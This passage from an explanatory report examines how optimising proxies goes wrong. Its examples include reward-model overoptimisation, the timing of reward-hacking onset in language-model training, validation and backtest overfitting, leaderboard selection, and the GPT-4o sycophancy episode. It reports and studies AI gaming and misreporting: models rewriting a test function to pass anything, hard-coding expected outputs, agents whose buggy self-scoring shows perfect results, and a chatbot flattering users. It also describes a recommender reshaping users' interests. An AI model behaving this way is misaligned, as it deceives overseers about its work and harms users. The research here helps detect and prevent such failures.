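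In the original work, Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 preference comparisons were barely better than chance and that more data helped beyond that point, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad and colleagues, whose theoretical ceiling appeared earlier, varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For their smallest proxy, growth with the square root of the logarithm of that number, as predicted, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. Growth with the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the data hardly separate the two. The data rule out growth in proportion to the number of comparisons (57%) or to its square root (80%).

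Aouad and colleagues tested their theory with best-of-n sampling and with a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning. They did not train any language model against the proxies, so they could not measure the training step at which the decline begins.

### Abrupt transitions

Curves this smooth may occur only with learned reward models. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) hand-wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing an Atari game. They trained networks of very different sizes on these rewards. Five of the nine proxies led to low true reward, and with four of those five, true reward fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size.

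In one traffic task, the designers want short commutes but reward high average speed. Small networks let their car merge onto the highway, which slows traffic a little. Larger networks stop the car on the ramp. The many cars on the highway then move faster, which raises the average speed, but the passengers in the stopped car never arrive. There is little room for a gradual transition between merging and stopping.

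Pan and colleagues trained each network separately, so these transitions occur between models and don't show when divergence begins within a single run. They matter to a developer whose next model is larger than the last, because tests of the smaller model may show nothing wrong. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward gave no warning either, since in most cases it was still positive in the trained networks.

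Pan and colleagues varied training time for only one proxy, in the Atari game. The true reward first rose with the proxy, then fell as training continued. Yet they list this proxy among those that caused no misalignment, apparently because the list is based on their comparison of network sizes. So training longer and using a larger network can have different effects, even with the same proxy.

It is unclear whether more capable models diverge sooner. When Gao and colleagues replaced their 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL, but they compared only those two sizes. The effect of capability may also depend on the kind of proxy. A learned reward model has many small errors that any language model can run into, while a hand-written reward may have one large loophole that only a capable network can find.

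### Timing a known bias

Researchers who want to time the onset of a single exploit in a language model need to know in advance what the exploit is. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built an environment called CHERRL for this purpose in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They also used it to test an agent that searches training logs for the onset. One language model, the clean judge, scores each answer between 0 and 1 against a written list of criteria. A second judge adds 0.5 if it finds one specific irrelevant feature. The sum is the reward, and the clean score serves as the reference.

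The clean score is part of the reward, so it is not a fully independent reference. If the model exploits a weakness in the clean judge, both scores rise. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on following instructions and on answering health questions. For each task they planted four biases in turn: particular words (lexical), a fixed structure (format), friendly closing phrases (tone) and praise of the answer itself (self-praise). Their onset rule has two conditions, both averaged over five steps:

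- The average gap between the reward and the clean score reaches 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12.
- Among answers with a reward of at least 0.99, the share that show the feature reaches 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%.

The onset is the first step at which both conditions hold. Wang and colleagues report the most frequent onset across the 12 possible combinations of thresholds, along with the range.

The bonus is either 0.5 or nothing, so a gap of 0.08 means that the second judge found the feature in 16% of answers, and a gap of 0.12 means 24%. Both conditions therefore depend on how often the model uses the shortcut, and neither requires the clean score to stall. The rule identifies when the shortcut spreads, which can begin before divergence does. In the six runs that met the rule, however, the clean score levelled off or fell afterwards.

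| Task and bias | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health, lexical | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Instructions, lexical | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |

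The last column gives scores on a separate benchmark for each task. The untrained model scored 42.8 on health and 31.7 on instructions, and training without a planted bias raised these to 47.4 and 33.3. The two self-praise runs had the latest onsets but ended with the lowest score on each benchmark, so a late onset did not mean mild damage. The tone and lexical runs on health questions lost most of the benefit of training but finished slightly above the untrained model.

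No exploit appeared in the other two settings, tone on instructions and format on health questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features are so rare in those tasks that the model needed more time to find them. This is plausible, since self-praise took more than 450 steps to appear on both tasks.

### Why some exploits start earlier

Wang and colleagues link the onset to how often a feature accompanied good answers early in training. They measure this with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful answer shows the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If a phrase appears in 10% of successful answers and 5% of unsuccessful ones, the ratio is about 2.1. A value above 1 means that training on quality alone would make the feature more common. They compute the ratio from the first 60 steps and count an answer as successful if its clean score exceeds 0.5.

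Within each task, a higher ratio always went with an earlier onset. Across all six runs the rank correlation is −0.83, and with so few runs a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The earliest onset, at step 68, came just after the 60-step window in which the ratio was measured, so the model was probably already learning that shortcut during the window. Initial frequency could instead explain the differences in onset, and the researchers use it to explain the two runs without an exploit. In four of the six runs the ratio is below 1, meaning that the feature was initially more common in bad answers, so a large enough bonus can evidently spread a shortcut that selection on quality alone would have eliminated.

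After the onset, shortcut use rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run except the format run on instructions. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether they mean percentage points, but the lexical run on health questions is consistent with that. In that run, shortcut use passed 20% at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111. In the takeover formula, this means the odds of shortcut use grew by about 10% per step. A developer who inspected the model every 50 steps could have found the shortcut in fewer than a fifth of the best answers at one check and in well over half at the next.

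Shortcut use rose much more slowly in the format run, reaching 20% at step 171 and 30% only at step 311. It passed 20% about 130 steps before the stated onset because the condition on the reward gap took longer to meet. The choice of threshold can move the onset by more than a hundred steps for a slow exploit, but moves it by only a few for a fast one.

Wang and colleagues attribute the slowness to the format's difficulty. When they asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format in 66% of trials and the other features in at least 95%. But a model with that success rate could in principle use the format far more than 30% of the time, and the explanation rests on one run.

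They also varied the size of the bonus. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70 for the lexical bias on health questions, and from step 316 to step 262 for the format bias on instructions. They conclude that the size of the bonus hardly affects how fast an exploit spreads once it has started. This is right for the format bias, but a small bonus did slow the lexical bias, which took 29 steps to go from 20% to 60% with a bonus of 0.3, compared with 18 steps with 0.5 and 20 with 1.0.

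The training algorithm may explain why larger bonuses made no further difference. GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning used here, samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Once the bonus accounts for most of the differences in reward, doubling it also roughly doubles the standard deviation, so the model receives nearly the same signal.

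### Forecasting the onset before training

Wang and colleagues appear to have made one run per setting, so it is unclear how much of the variation in onset is due to chance. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, made repeated runs, 325 in total across 33 training recipes, using about 9,000 GPU-hours. A recipe specifies the starting model, the order of the training problems and settings such as the learning rate. They trained two versions of Qwen3, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, to solve programming problems.

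Each environment had a planted loophole. In the first, the prompt gives the name of the function that will check the solution, run_tests(), but not its code, and a model can earn full reward by writing its own version that accepts anything. In the second, a solution only has to pass the examples in the prompt, so a model can copy the expected outputs into its code. Deng and colleagues define the onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers use the exploit. The gap condition in CHERRL is met at a much earlier stage, when 16% to 24% of answers use an exploit.

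In these runs, the initial rate of exploitation did not determine the onset. One starting model exploited the loophole more often than another before training but took longer to reach the halfway point. The same starting model also reached it at very different times under different training recipes.

The arithmetic of GRPO shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives 16 answers to a problem, one of which uses the exploit, and an answer earns 3.5 if it passes and 0.5 if it only compiles. If the other 15 only compile, the exploit's reward is 3.9 standard deviations above the group's average. If eight of the others are honest solutions, it is only 0.9 above. GRPO thus reinforces an equally rare exploit more than four times as strongly on a problem the model can't otherwise solve.

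SimHack, their simulator, leaves out the model's weights altogether. For each training problem it stores the probabilities that an answer is correct, uses the exploit or does neither, starting from rates measured before training. A simulated step has three parts:

1. The recipe selects the problems, and the simulator draws the planned number of answers to each from the stored probabilities.
2. Each answer receives a score relative to the other answers to the same problem, as in GRPO.
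3. These relative scores shift the stored probabilities for all problems, including those outside the current batch.

The shifts apply to log-odds. If Δ is how far training has changed the log-odds of a correct answer or an exploit on some problem, the update is

Δ(new) = Δ + η (A × Δ + B)

where η follows the learning rate and A and B depend on the batch. A strengthens or weakens the changes made so far. B adds a new push, for instance when a rewarded exploit on one problem makes exploits more likely on another. The full version also smooths these updates over successive steps. Deng and colleagues fit the strength of the influences between problems to a few recorded runs and then keep it fixed while simulating new recipes.

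### How accurate the forecasts are

In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with one recipe. They then forecast the median onset for eight recipes on the 4-billion-parameter model and compared each forecast with ten real runs. The forecasts were off by 11.3% on average and 19.3% at worst. The rank correlation between forecast and observed onsets was 0.85.

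The error was exactly zero for one recipe with a low learning rate, probably because its runs never reached the threshold. Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset for such runs. Without this recipe, the average error is 12.9%.

Onset also varies by chance between real runs of the same recipe. When Deng and colleagues split a recipe's ten runs into two halves, the median onset of one half differed from that of the other by 23.5% on average. They use this figure as a baseline, which SimHack beats, but splitting the runs inflates the baseline's error, because when one half contains the late runs, the other contains the early ones. A forecast at the centre of all ten runs would miss each half's median by about half as much, or 12%. SimHack is therefore about as accurate as a test with ten runs can show. If CHERRL's onsets vary to a similar degree, chance could explain the difference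 between steps 68 and 91, but not the difference between 91 and 460.

The ten small runs used about 133 GPU-hours and one run of the larger model used about 49, so the simulator saves compute overall once it replaces three large runs.

### Changing the recipe to delay an exploit

Sampling more answers per problem made the onset come earlier in training, presumably because a larger batch is more likely to contain a rare exploit. But a step with 64 answers per problem uses four times as many answers as a step with 16, so an onset that comes after fewer steps does not necessarily come after fewer sampled answers.

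The order of the problems also mattered. In these experiments, starting with easy problems, as developers often do, led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the exploit. This agrees with the GRPO arithmetic above.

They then used the simulator to choose four hand-designed problem orders that were forecast to have late onsets, and trained real models on them. On average, these runs reached the onset 96.6% later than runs with four simpler orders, and before the onset they solved 4.7% more problems honestly, in relative terms. The simpler orders include the easy-first order and one that puts the most exploitable problems first, so the gain over a random order may be smaller. However, runs that never reached the threshold are counted as reaching it at the last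 step, which understates the delay.

The simulator can also rank training problems by how strongly an exploit on one spreads to others. In the environment that checked only the printed examples, many answers with ordinary mistakes passed, and few answers contained plainly hard-coded outputs, but the hard-coded ones came to dominate training. In one of the highest-ranked problems, the model had written out the expected results for three particular inputs and returned zero for everything else. A monitor that tracked only the most common kind of failure could have missed the hard-coding before it spread.

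### Planted loopholes and labelled exploits

The onset times in both environments depend on loopholes the researchers planted. Every programming problem contained one, and the bonus from CHERRL's second judge applied on every prompt. In ordinary training a loophole may affect only a few tasks, and models would then find it later, by an unknown amount. The models were also small. The forecasts carried over from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but the abrupt transitions that Pan and colleagues found are a reason not to extrapolate much further.

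SimHack also can't anticipate an exploit that the detector doesn't recognise, because it learns from runs in which a detector has sorted every answer into one of its three categories. If such an exploit passed the hidden tests, the simulator would count it as correct. Choosing recipes by their forecast onset is also selection on a proxy, and the recipe with the latest forecast onset might only be the best at delaying exploits that developers already know how to detect.

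## Records of automated model selection: validation scores, leaderboards and backtests

Everyday model selection has no deliberately planted loopholes, unlike the timed training runs. A team trains many candidates, scores each on a validation set (examples kept out of training) and keeps the one that scores best. The score usually measures the right quantity, such as accuracy, but on a limited number of examples, so part of every score is luck. Researchers have often rescored the same candidates on fresh examples, which can show what the selection gained and lost.

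### Selection bias in a validation score

In an early account of the problem, Cawley and Talbot (2010) treated a validation score as an estimate with a bias and a variance, as Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) recount in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*. The variance leads to the regressional form of Goodhart's law, in which selection favours lucky scores. On synthetic data, validation performance could keep improving while test performance got worse. The evidence from real data was more limited, and mainly showed that a more flexible model could overfit the validation set more than a simpler one. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) add in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that the resulting error could be as large as the differences between learning algorithms.

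With a larger validation set, the winning model is usually more accurate and its score is less inflated. Suppose 500 candidates have an average true accuracy of 80%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. With 100 validation examples, the winner scores about 92.5% on average, but its true accuracy is about 80.7%. With 10,000 examples, the winner scores about 83.3% and its true accuracy is 82.8%.

Luck of this kind would not make the average winner worse as the number of candidates grows. A group of weak candidates with especially noisy scores could make it worse, because most of the extreme scores would come from that group.

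### How often tuning goes too far

In hyperparameter tuning, each candidate is a configuration, or set of training settings. Schneider and colleagues use the term *overtuning* for runs in which the current leader on validation has a higher test error than an earlier leader. To compare runs, they divide the increase from the lowest test error any leader had reached by that leader's improvement over the first configuration. If tuning starts at a test error of 20%, reaches 15% and ends at 16%, relative overtuning is 0.2. If it ends at 21%, the value is 1.2, and the team would have done better to keep the first configuration.

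Schneider and colleagues computed this measure for seven published collections of tuning runs. About 60% of runs showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of the improvement. In about 10%, the final configuration was worse than the first. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half the runs had some and more than 15% ended with a worse configuration than they started with.

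These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved test performance by less than 0.001, so the runs with a known severe loss are about 6% of the total. Some of the excluded runs may also have ended below their starting point. Noise in the test set also inflates the measure somewhat, because the earlier leader with the best test score was partly lucky.

They also modelled what makes overtuning more likely, using 14,400 runs of random search with 500 configurations each. The fitted odds roughly double over the first 250 configurations, peak near 380 and then decline slightly, so doubling an already long search adds little risk. The choice of algorithm has a larger effect, with odds five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, as for a simple linear model. Having 5,000 observations instead of 500 roughly halves the odds, and averaging over 25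 validation splits instead of using one cuts them by almost 40%.

They also compared scoring every configuration on the same split of the data, as developers normally do, with drawing a new split for each. In runs that used a single held-out split and the area under the ROC curve (a measure of how well a classifier ranks examples), new splits widened the final gap between validation and test performance by about 0.055, but the chosen configurations came about 0.006 closer to the best ones tried. A monitor that tracked only the gap would therefore have flagged the better procedure as a problem.

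Stopping the search early reduced the extent of overtuning by only about a quarter in cases where overtuning occurred. Schneider and colleagues suggest that early stopping can also miss configurations that really are better.

### Research agents that grade their own work

AI research agents automate more of this process by writing the training code as well as choosing the settings. MLE-bench tests them on past contests from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. An agent trains many models, picks one by its validation score and submits it, and the hidden test score determines whether the submission would have won a medal.

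Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, combined several search methods with several sets of editing operations. The best combination raised the share of medals on an easier version of the benchmark from 39.6% to 47.7%. Choosing each agent's submission by test score instead of validation score would have added 9 to 13 percentage points, so better selection among models the agents had already trained would have helped about as much as a better search. This comparison overstates the benefit of better selection, because choosing by test score favors submissions that did well on the test by chance, and the same test decides the medals.

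*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) reports that local validation scores predicted test performance with only 72.2% accuracy. For two normally distributed scores, ranking 72% of pairs correctly corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64.

Earlier work found that agents' test performance peaked and then declined as they searched longer, and attributed the decline to overfitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation by comparing two setups. In the researchers' usual setup, agents made their own validation splits and reported their own scores. In the other, the researchers fixed the splits, hid the labels and scored every candidate outside the agent's environment. They used one hidden set to guide the search and another, untouched until the end, to choose the submission. The table gives the average percentile the submissions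 would have reached in the contests, with standard errors of about four points.

| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Hidden and fixed | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Performance stalled after the first day with self-reported scores but continued to improve with hidden evaluation. The gains reported in the paper's text, 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, are slightly smaller than the differences in the table.

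Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested whether agents were overfitting the search set by also using that set to choose submissions. Overfitting should have made these submissions clearly worse than those chosen on the untouched set, and their test performance should have fallen over time. The difference was marginal, and test performance kept rising. They conclude that inconsistent evaluation caused the earlier decline. The table supports this, because the rows already differed by 16.5 points after three hours, before agents had much time to overfit. But the hidden setup changed several things at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

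Self-reporting also allowed scoring errors. In some runs, a bug in the evaluation code gave a perfect validation score regardless of the data, which ended all further progress. The selection rule in *AIRA2* picks the top candidate in a population of 100 as a parent about six times as often as an average one, so a candidate with such a bug has many descendants, and those that inherit the bug also get perfect scores.

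*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that the gap between self-chosen and best submissions was largest for strategies that share little information between attempts. It proposes, but did not test, that the gap grows with the number of different validation methods in the pool rather than the number of submissions. It also tried strict validation instructions and a hidden validation set, but with too few runs for firm conclusions.

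### Private variants on a leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where companies compete, visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models, and the votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how an organisation can test several variants there privately, publish the best and withdraw the rest. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the highest expected score by about 50 points. On the usual rating scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of votes.

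The highest of 20 normally distributed scores lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 27 points between variants. If that spread reflects real differences, the organisation has found a model that voters prefer. If it comes from too few votes, the lead should shrink as votes accumulate. The simulated gain alone doesn't show which explanation is right. In either case, an organisation that submits one model is at a disadvantage against one that submits twenty. More votes also can't correct for useless traits that voters reward, such as a confident tone.

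### Why years of test-set reuse did little harm

Two studies from 2019, recounted by Bertran and colleagues, suggest that the best-known benchmarks in machine learning are still useful even though thousands of researchers have tuned models on the same test sets. Selection on a finite sample may therefore not always be this harmful. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Contestants could see the public ranking throughout and adapt to it, while the final ranking used separate data.

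Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks, by following the original procedures. Accuracy dropped noticeably on the new images, but models that scored higher on the old test sets mostly scored higher on the new ones too, so the old scores were still a good guide for choosing between models.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If researchers fix k models in advance and test them on n examples, then with probability 1 − δ every measured accuracy lies within

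√( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

of the truth. For 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, this is 2.3 percentage points for 1,000 models and 3.0 for a million. The number of models hardly matters because it enters only through a logarithm.

Contestants who adapt to their scores break the assumption that the models were fixed in advance. The count k must then include every model they could have reached under any feedback, and may be enormous. Mania and colleagues (2019) propose that the effective number stays small because competing models are similar. For two unrelated models with 90% accuracy, the difference in accuracy measured on 10,000 examples has a standard error of about 0.42 percentage points. If one model is right and the other wrong on only 5% of examples, the standard error is at most 0.22 points. Feldman and colleagues (2019) show that overfitting a test set is also harder when there are many possible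 labels.

Bertran and colleagues propose that successful training strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words, so there are few of them. They tested this with agents based on Claude Opus on eight datasets. One agent, the explorer, used validation scores to improve a model for up to several hundred iterations. A second agent wrote down the explorer's strategy in at most 32 tokens, and a third trained a new model from that note and the training data alone. In 38 of 41 comparisons, the new model came within 5% of the explorer's validation result or beat it. The explorer's validation and holdout scores also stayed close to each other throughout.

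In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model beat the previous best. On all eight datasets, it did as well as it had with full scores. With 50 attempts and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of such answers, so a search that uses only these answers can produce at most that many final models. With 5,000 validation examples, the formula then guarantees that the measured accuracy is within 4.7 points of the true accuracy.

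Bertran and colleagues also produced overfitting on purpose. They gave explorers direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise validation performance by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. They then tried to reproduce each checkpoint from a 128-token note and flagged it if the new model's validation result was more than 5% worse than the original's. This check flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the other 64, a false-alarm rate of 9%. The check requires another training run but no second test set.

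Testing whether another agent can reproduce a score from a written note would not catch an exploit that is easy to describe. The evolved cache policies that won by keeping the whole cache did so by deleting one expression, and a note telling another agent to leave out the size limit would reproduce their score exactly. The evidence from Kaggle and ImageNet is limited in the same way, because in both cases the score was a finite sample of the right measure, so larger samples reduce the error. If a judge favours long answers, grading more answers only measures that preference more precisely.

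Sample size also helps explain why these results differ from those of the overtuning study. In that study's smallest setting, 100 of 500 observations are held out for validation, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. On 25,000 ImageNet images, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of less than 0.3 points.

### Strategies chosen on past profits

Traders backtest a strategy by applying it to past prices. They usually score it by its Sharpe ratio, the average profit above the risk-free return divided by its standard deviation, scaled to one year. Profit fluctuates so much that it takes 43 years of data to distinguish a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 from noise with 99.9% confidence, according to *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (Rej, Seager and Bouchaud, 2019).

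Sun and Lyuu (2022), in *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting*, demonstrate overfitting on 800 days of simulated prices that moved at random. They searched all combinations of entry day, holding time, stop-loss and direction for the best result on the first 400 days. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.62 on those days and −1.02 on the next 400. On 2,000 further random price series, its average Sharpe ratio was close to zero, as it must be when prices move at random.

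Jacquier, Muhle-Karbe and Mulligan (2025), in *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models*, cite several studies that compare backtests with later performance, including Wiecki and colleagues' 2016 study of 888 trading algorithms. In these studies, real strategies also tended to perform significantly worse than in their backtests, by amounts that varied widely with the dataset. A common rule of thumb is to halve the backtested Sharpe ratio.

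A strategy can fall short of its backtest even if it wasn't chosen from among several, because fitting its parameters to past prices also fits some noise. In a simulation of commodity trading by Jacquier and colleagues, a strategy fitted on ten years of data kept only 30% of its Sharpe ratio afterwards. Longer histories and fewer parameters raised this share.

Rej and colleagues model a researcher who adjusts a strategy until its backtest reaches a target Sharpe ratio. They assume that every adjustment fits noise and slightly worsens future profit. With a target of 0.7 and true Sharpe ratios of 0.3 to 0.5, the backtest overstates future performance by a factor of about two. More data doesn't remove the problem in this model. With a true ratio of 0.5 and adjustments that change a twentieth of the history, the factor approaches 1.6 for very long backtests, because a strategy whose true ratio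 is below the target then almost always needs adjusting. The assumption that no adjustment helps is harsh, and they present it as a cautious base case.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey and colleagues devised a test of the selection procedure itself. It asks how often the strategy that wins on one part of the history falls into the lower half of the field on the rest. Suppose a trader has four strategies with these quarterly profits:

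| Strategy | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | −3 | −1 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| C | −3 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A has the best year, so the trader would choose it. The test then takes three steps:

1. Split the four quarters into two for selection and two for checking, in all six possible ways.
2. For each split, find the strategy with the highest profit in the selection quarters.
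3. Rank that strategy against the others in the checking quarters.

| Selection quarters | Winner | Rank in the other quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Q1, Q2 | A | 4th |
| Q1, Q3 | A | 3rd |
| Q1, Q4 | A | 4th |
| Q2, Q3 | C | 4th |
| Q2, Q4 | B | 2nd |
| Q3, Q4 | C | 4th |

The winner ranks in the lower half in five of six splits, so the estimated probability of backtest overfitting is 83%. If the strategies differed only by luck, this estimate would average about 50%. A real application would use many more time blocks and usually the Sharpe ratio instead of total profit.

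A low value shows that selection tends to pick above-average strategies, but every strategy might still lose money. The estimate is also too optimistic if the trader left failed strategies out of the table or designed the strategies after looking at the whole history. Developers of language models could run the same test on a table of models and groups of benchmark questions. This would detect selection by luck, but no test that splits one kind of score can detect that the benchmark measures the wrong thing.

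Sun and Lyuu suggest a simpler warning sign, a strategy that does well while nearly identical ones do badly. On random prices, Sharpe ratios differed sharply between neighbouring settings of a moving-average strategy, and the best setting's ratio was based on only four trades. On a simulated series where profitable settings existed, the ratios varied smoothly.

### Correcting for the number of trials

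A Sharpe ratio means less if it is the best of many. For N independent strategies with no real profit and y years of data, the best is expected to have a Sharpe ratio of about

i(N) / √y

where i(N) is the expected highest of N standard normal draws, as in the best-of-n calculation. Over five years, this is 0.69 for 10 strategies, 1.12 for 100 and 1.45 for 1,000. Bailey and colleagues turn the formula round to obtain a minimum backtest length. For the lucky winner's expected Sharpe ratio to stay below 1, a trader needs at least 2.4 years of data after 10 trials, 6.3 after 100 and 10.5 after 1,000.

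Harvey and Liu instead reduce the Sharpe ratio itself. They convert it into a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if the strategy had no real profit. They adjust the p-value for the number of trials, most simply by multiplying the two, and convert the result back into a Sharpe ratio. With ten years of data and 100 trials, this multiplication lowers a ratio of 1.0 to about 0.45, a cut of 55%, but a ratio of 1.5 only to 1.17, a cut of 22%. The usual rule of halving the ratio therefore cuts weak results too little and strong ones too much.

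Both corrections require an accurate count of the trials. They correct too much if the count includes every variant when most are nearly identical, and too little if the trader discarded the failures and they are missing from the count.

### When selection finds what training had missed

In all these cases, selection exploited noise. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied selection on a score that was accurate but could be raised in an unwanted way. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks better by learning what its users like, or by changing the users so that they are easier to predict.

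Population-based training trains several learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes the copies' settings, such as the learning rate. Each copy keeps everything the original has learned, so the process has heredity as well as variation and selection.

In one experiment, each learner repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Defecting raised its current reward by 0.5 but lowered its next reward by 1. The training algorithm optimized only the current reward, so learners should always have learned to defect, and without population-based training they did. But always cooperating earns 0 per step, while always defecting earns −0.5. Population-based training compares learners and copies the better performers, so it copied the cooperators. With large populations, learners often ended up cooperating, which counts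 as a failure because the designers wanted a system that ignores its effects on the future.

Larger populations and more frequent copying made cooperation more likely. Learners cooperated even when the outer loop evaluated only a single step, because a learner that cooperates now has probably cooperated just before and is benefiting from it. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, also failed this test in three of five runs without an outer loop, so an outer loop isn't the only possible cause.

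Krueger and colleagues then simulated the news recommender, with accuracy in predicting clicks as the proxy. Showing users a topic increased their interest in it, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. With 20 learners and copying every ten steps, accuracy rose faster than in ordinary training, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

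Faster learning alone might have changed users more, so the researchers compared the two methods at equal accuracy. Population-based training changed users less than ordinary training did below 60% accuracy, and more above it. A test on only weak recommenders would therefore have made the outer loop look harmless. The size of the effect is weak evidence about real platforms, because the researchers wrote the rules by which users change.

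As a remedy, they moved learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that another learner received the benefit of cooperating. This largely stopped the unwanted cooperation in the simple experiment but did not work well in the recommender. There, they measured how far users' interests had moved from their starting values. Fresh data from the current users would have shown only that the predictions had improved.

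## Deployed products chosen for engagement or revenue

When a company chooses between versions of a live product, outsiders can't rescore the losing candidates. At best they learn which version won and on what measure, who had doubts, and how long the company took to act. The proxies are commercial, such as return visits, time spent and revenue. The reference measures, where there are any, are mostly surveys, complaints and the judgment of staff.

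### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT when an update made it *sycophantic*. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. Within days of withdrawing the update, OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The following sequence is based on these three sources.

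| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| March | OpenAI's leaders receive puzzling emails from users who feel that ChatGPT understands them as no person ever has |
| Late March | OpenAI releases an update known internally as GG |
| April | A candidate called HH wins the A/B test; the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone finds it "off" |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases HH to all users, who soon complain of flattery |
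| 27 April | OpenAI decides to withdraw HH and changes the model's standing instructions late that night |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts going back to GG, which takes about 24 hours |
| August | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as the default model |

OpenAI's engineers built many model versions with slightly different training recipes, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations, and tested those with some users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one version, HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The rate at which users returned had by then become an important measure for the product team. OpenAI has not published how large HH's lead was, how many candidates it beat or how long the test lasted.

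The accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, people who talked to the model before release noticed a problem that the metrics had not shown. OpenAI has not disclosed how often the same testers disliked an update that turned out to be harmless, so their false-alarm rate is unknown and it is hard to say how good a monitor they were.

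The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this fault. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the tests also used these ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The model had been trained to earn users' approval and passed tests that largely measured it, so the tests were not a reference measure. The offline evaluations, which run on fixed sets of prompts, could have served as one, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy.

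OpenAI also suspects that several changes in the update interacted. Each change, including better use of memory and fresher data, had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing changes one at a time cannot reveal such an interaction, and testing every pair soon requires many tests, since ten changes make 45 pairs.

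A small test can also miss harm that affects few users. In a later sample of conversations, taken after GPT-5's release, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. If an update raised that rate by half, to 0.105%, a test would need about 110,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and somebody would have to classify their conversations. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, influence operations and child exploitation, and the company did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

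### After the rollback

OpenAI took about three days from the first day of release to change the instructions and about five to restore the earlier model. But the earlier model had the same fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because the exploit and useful skills were in the same weights, so going back further would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

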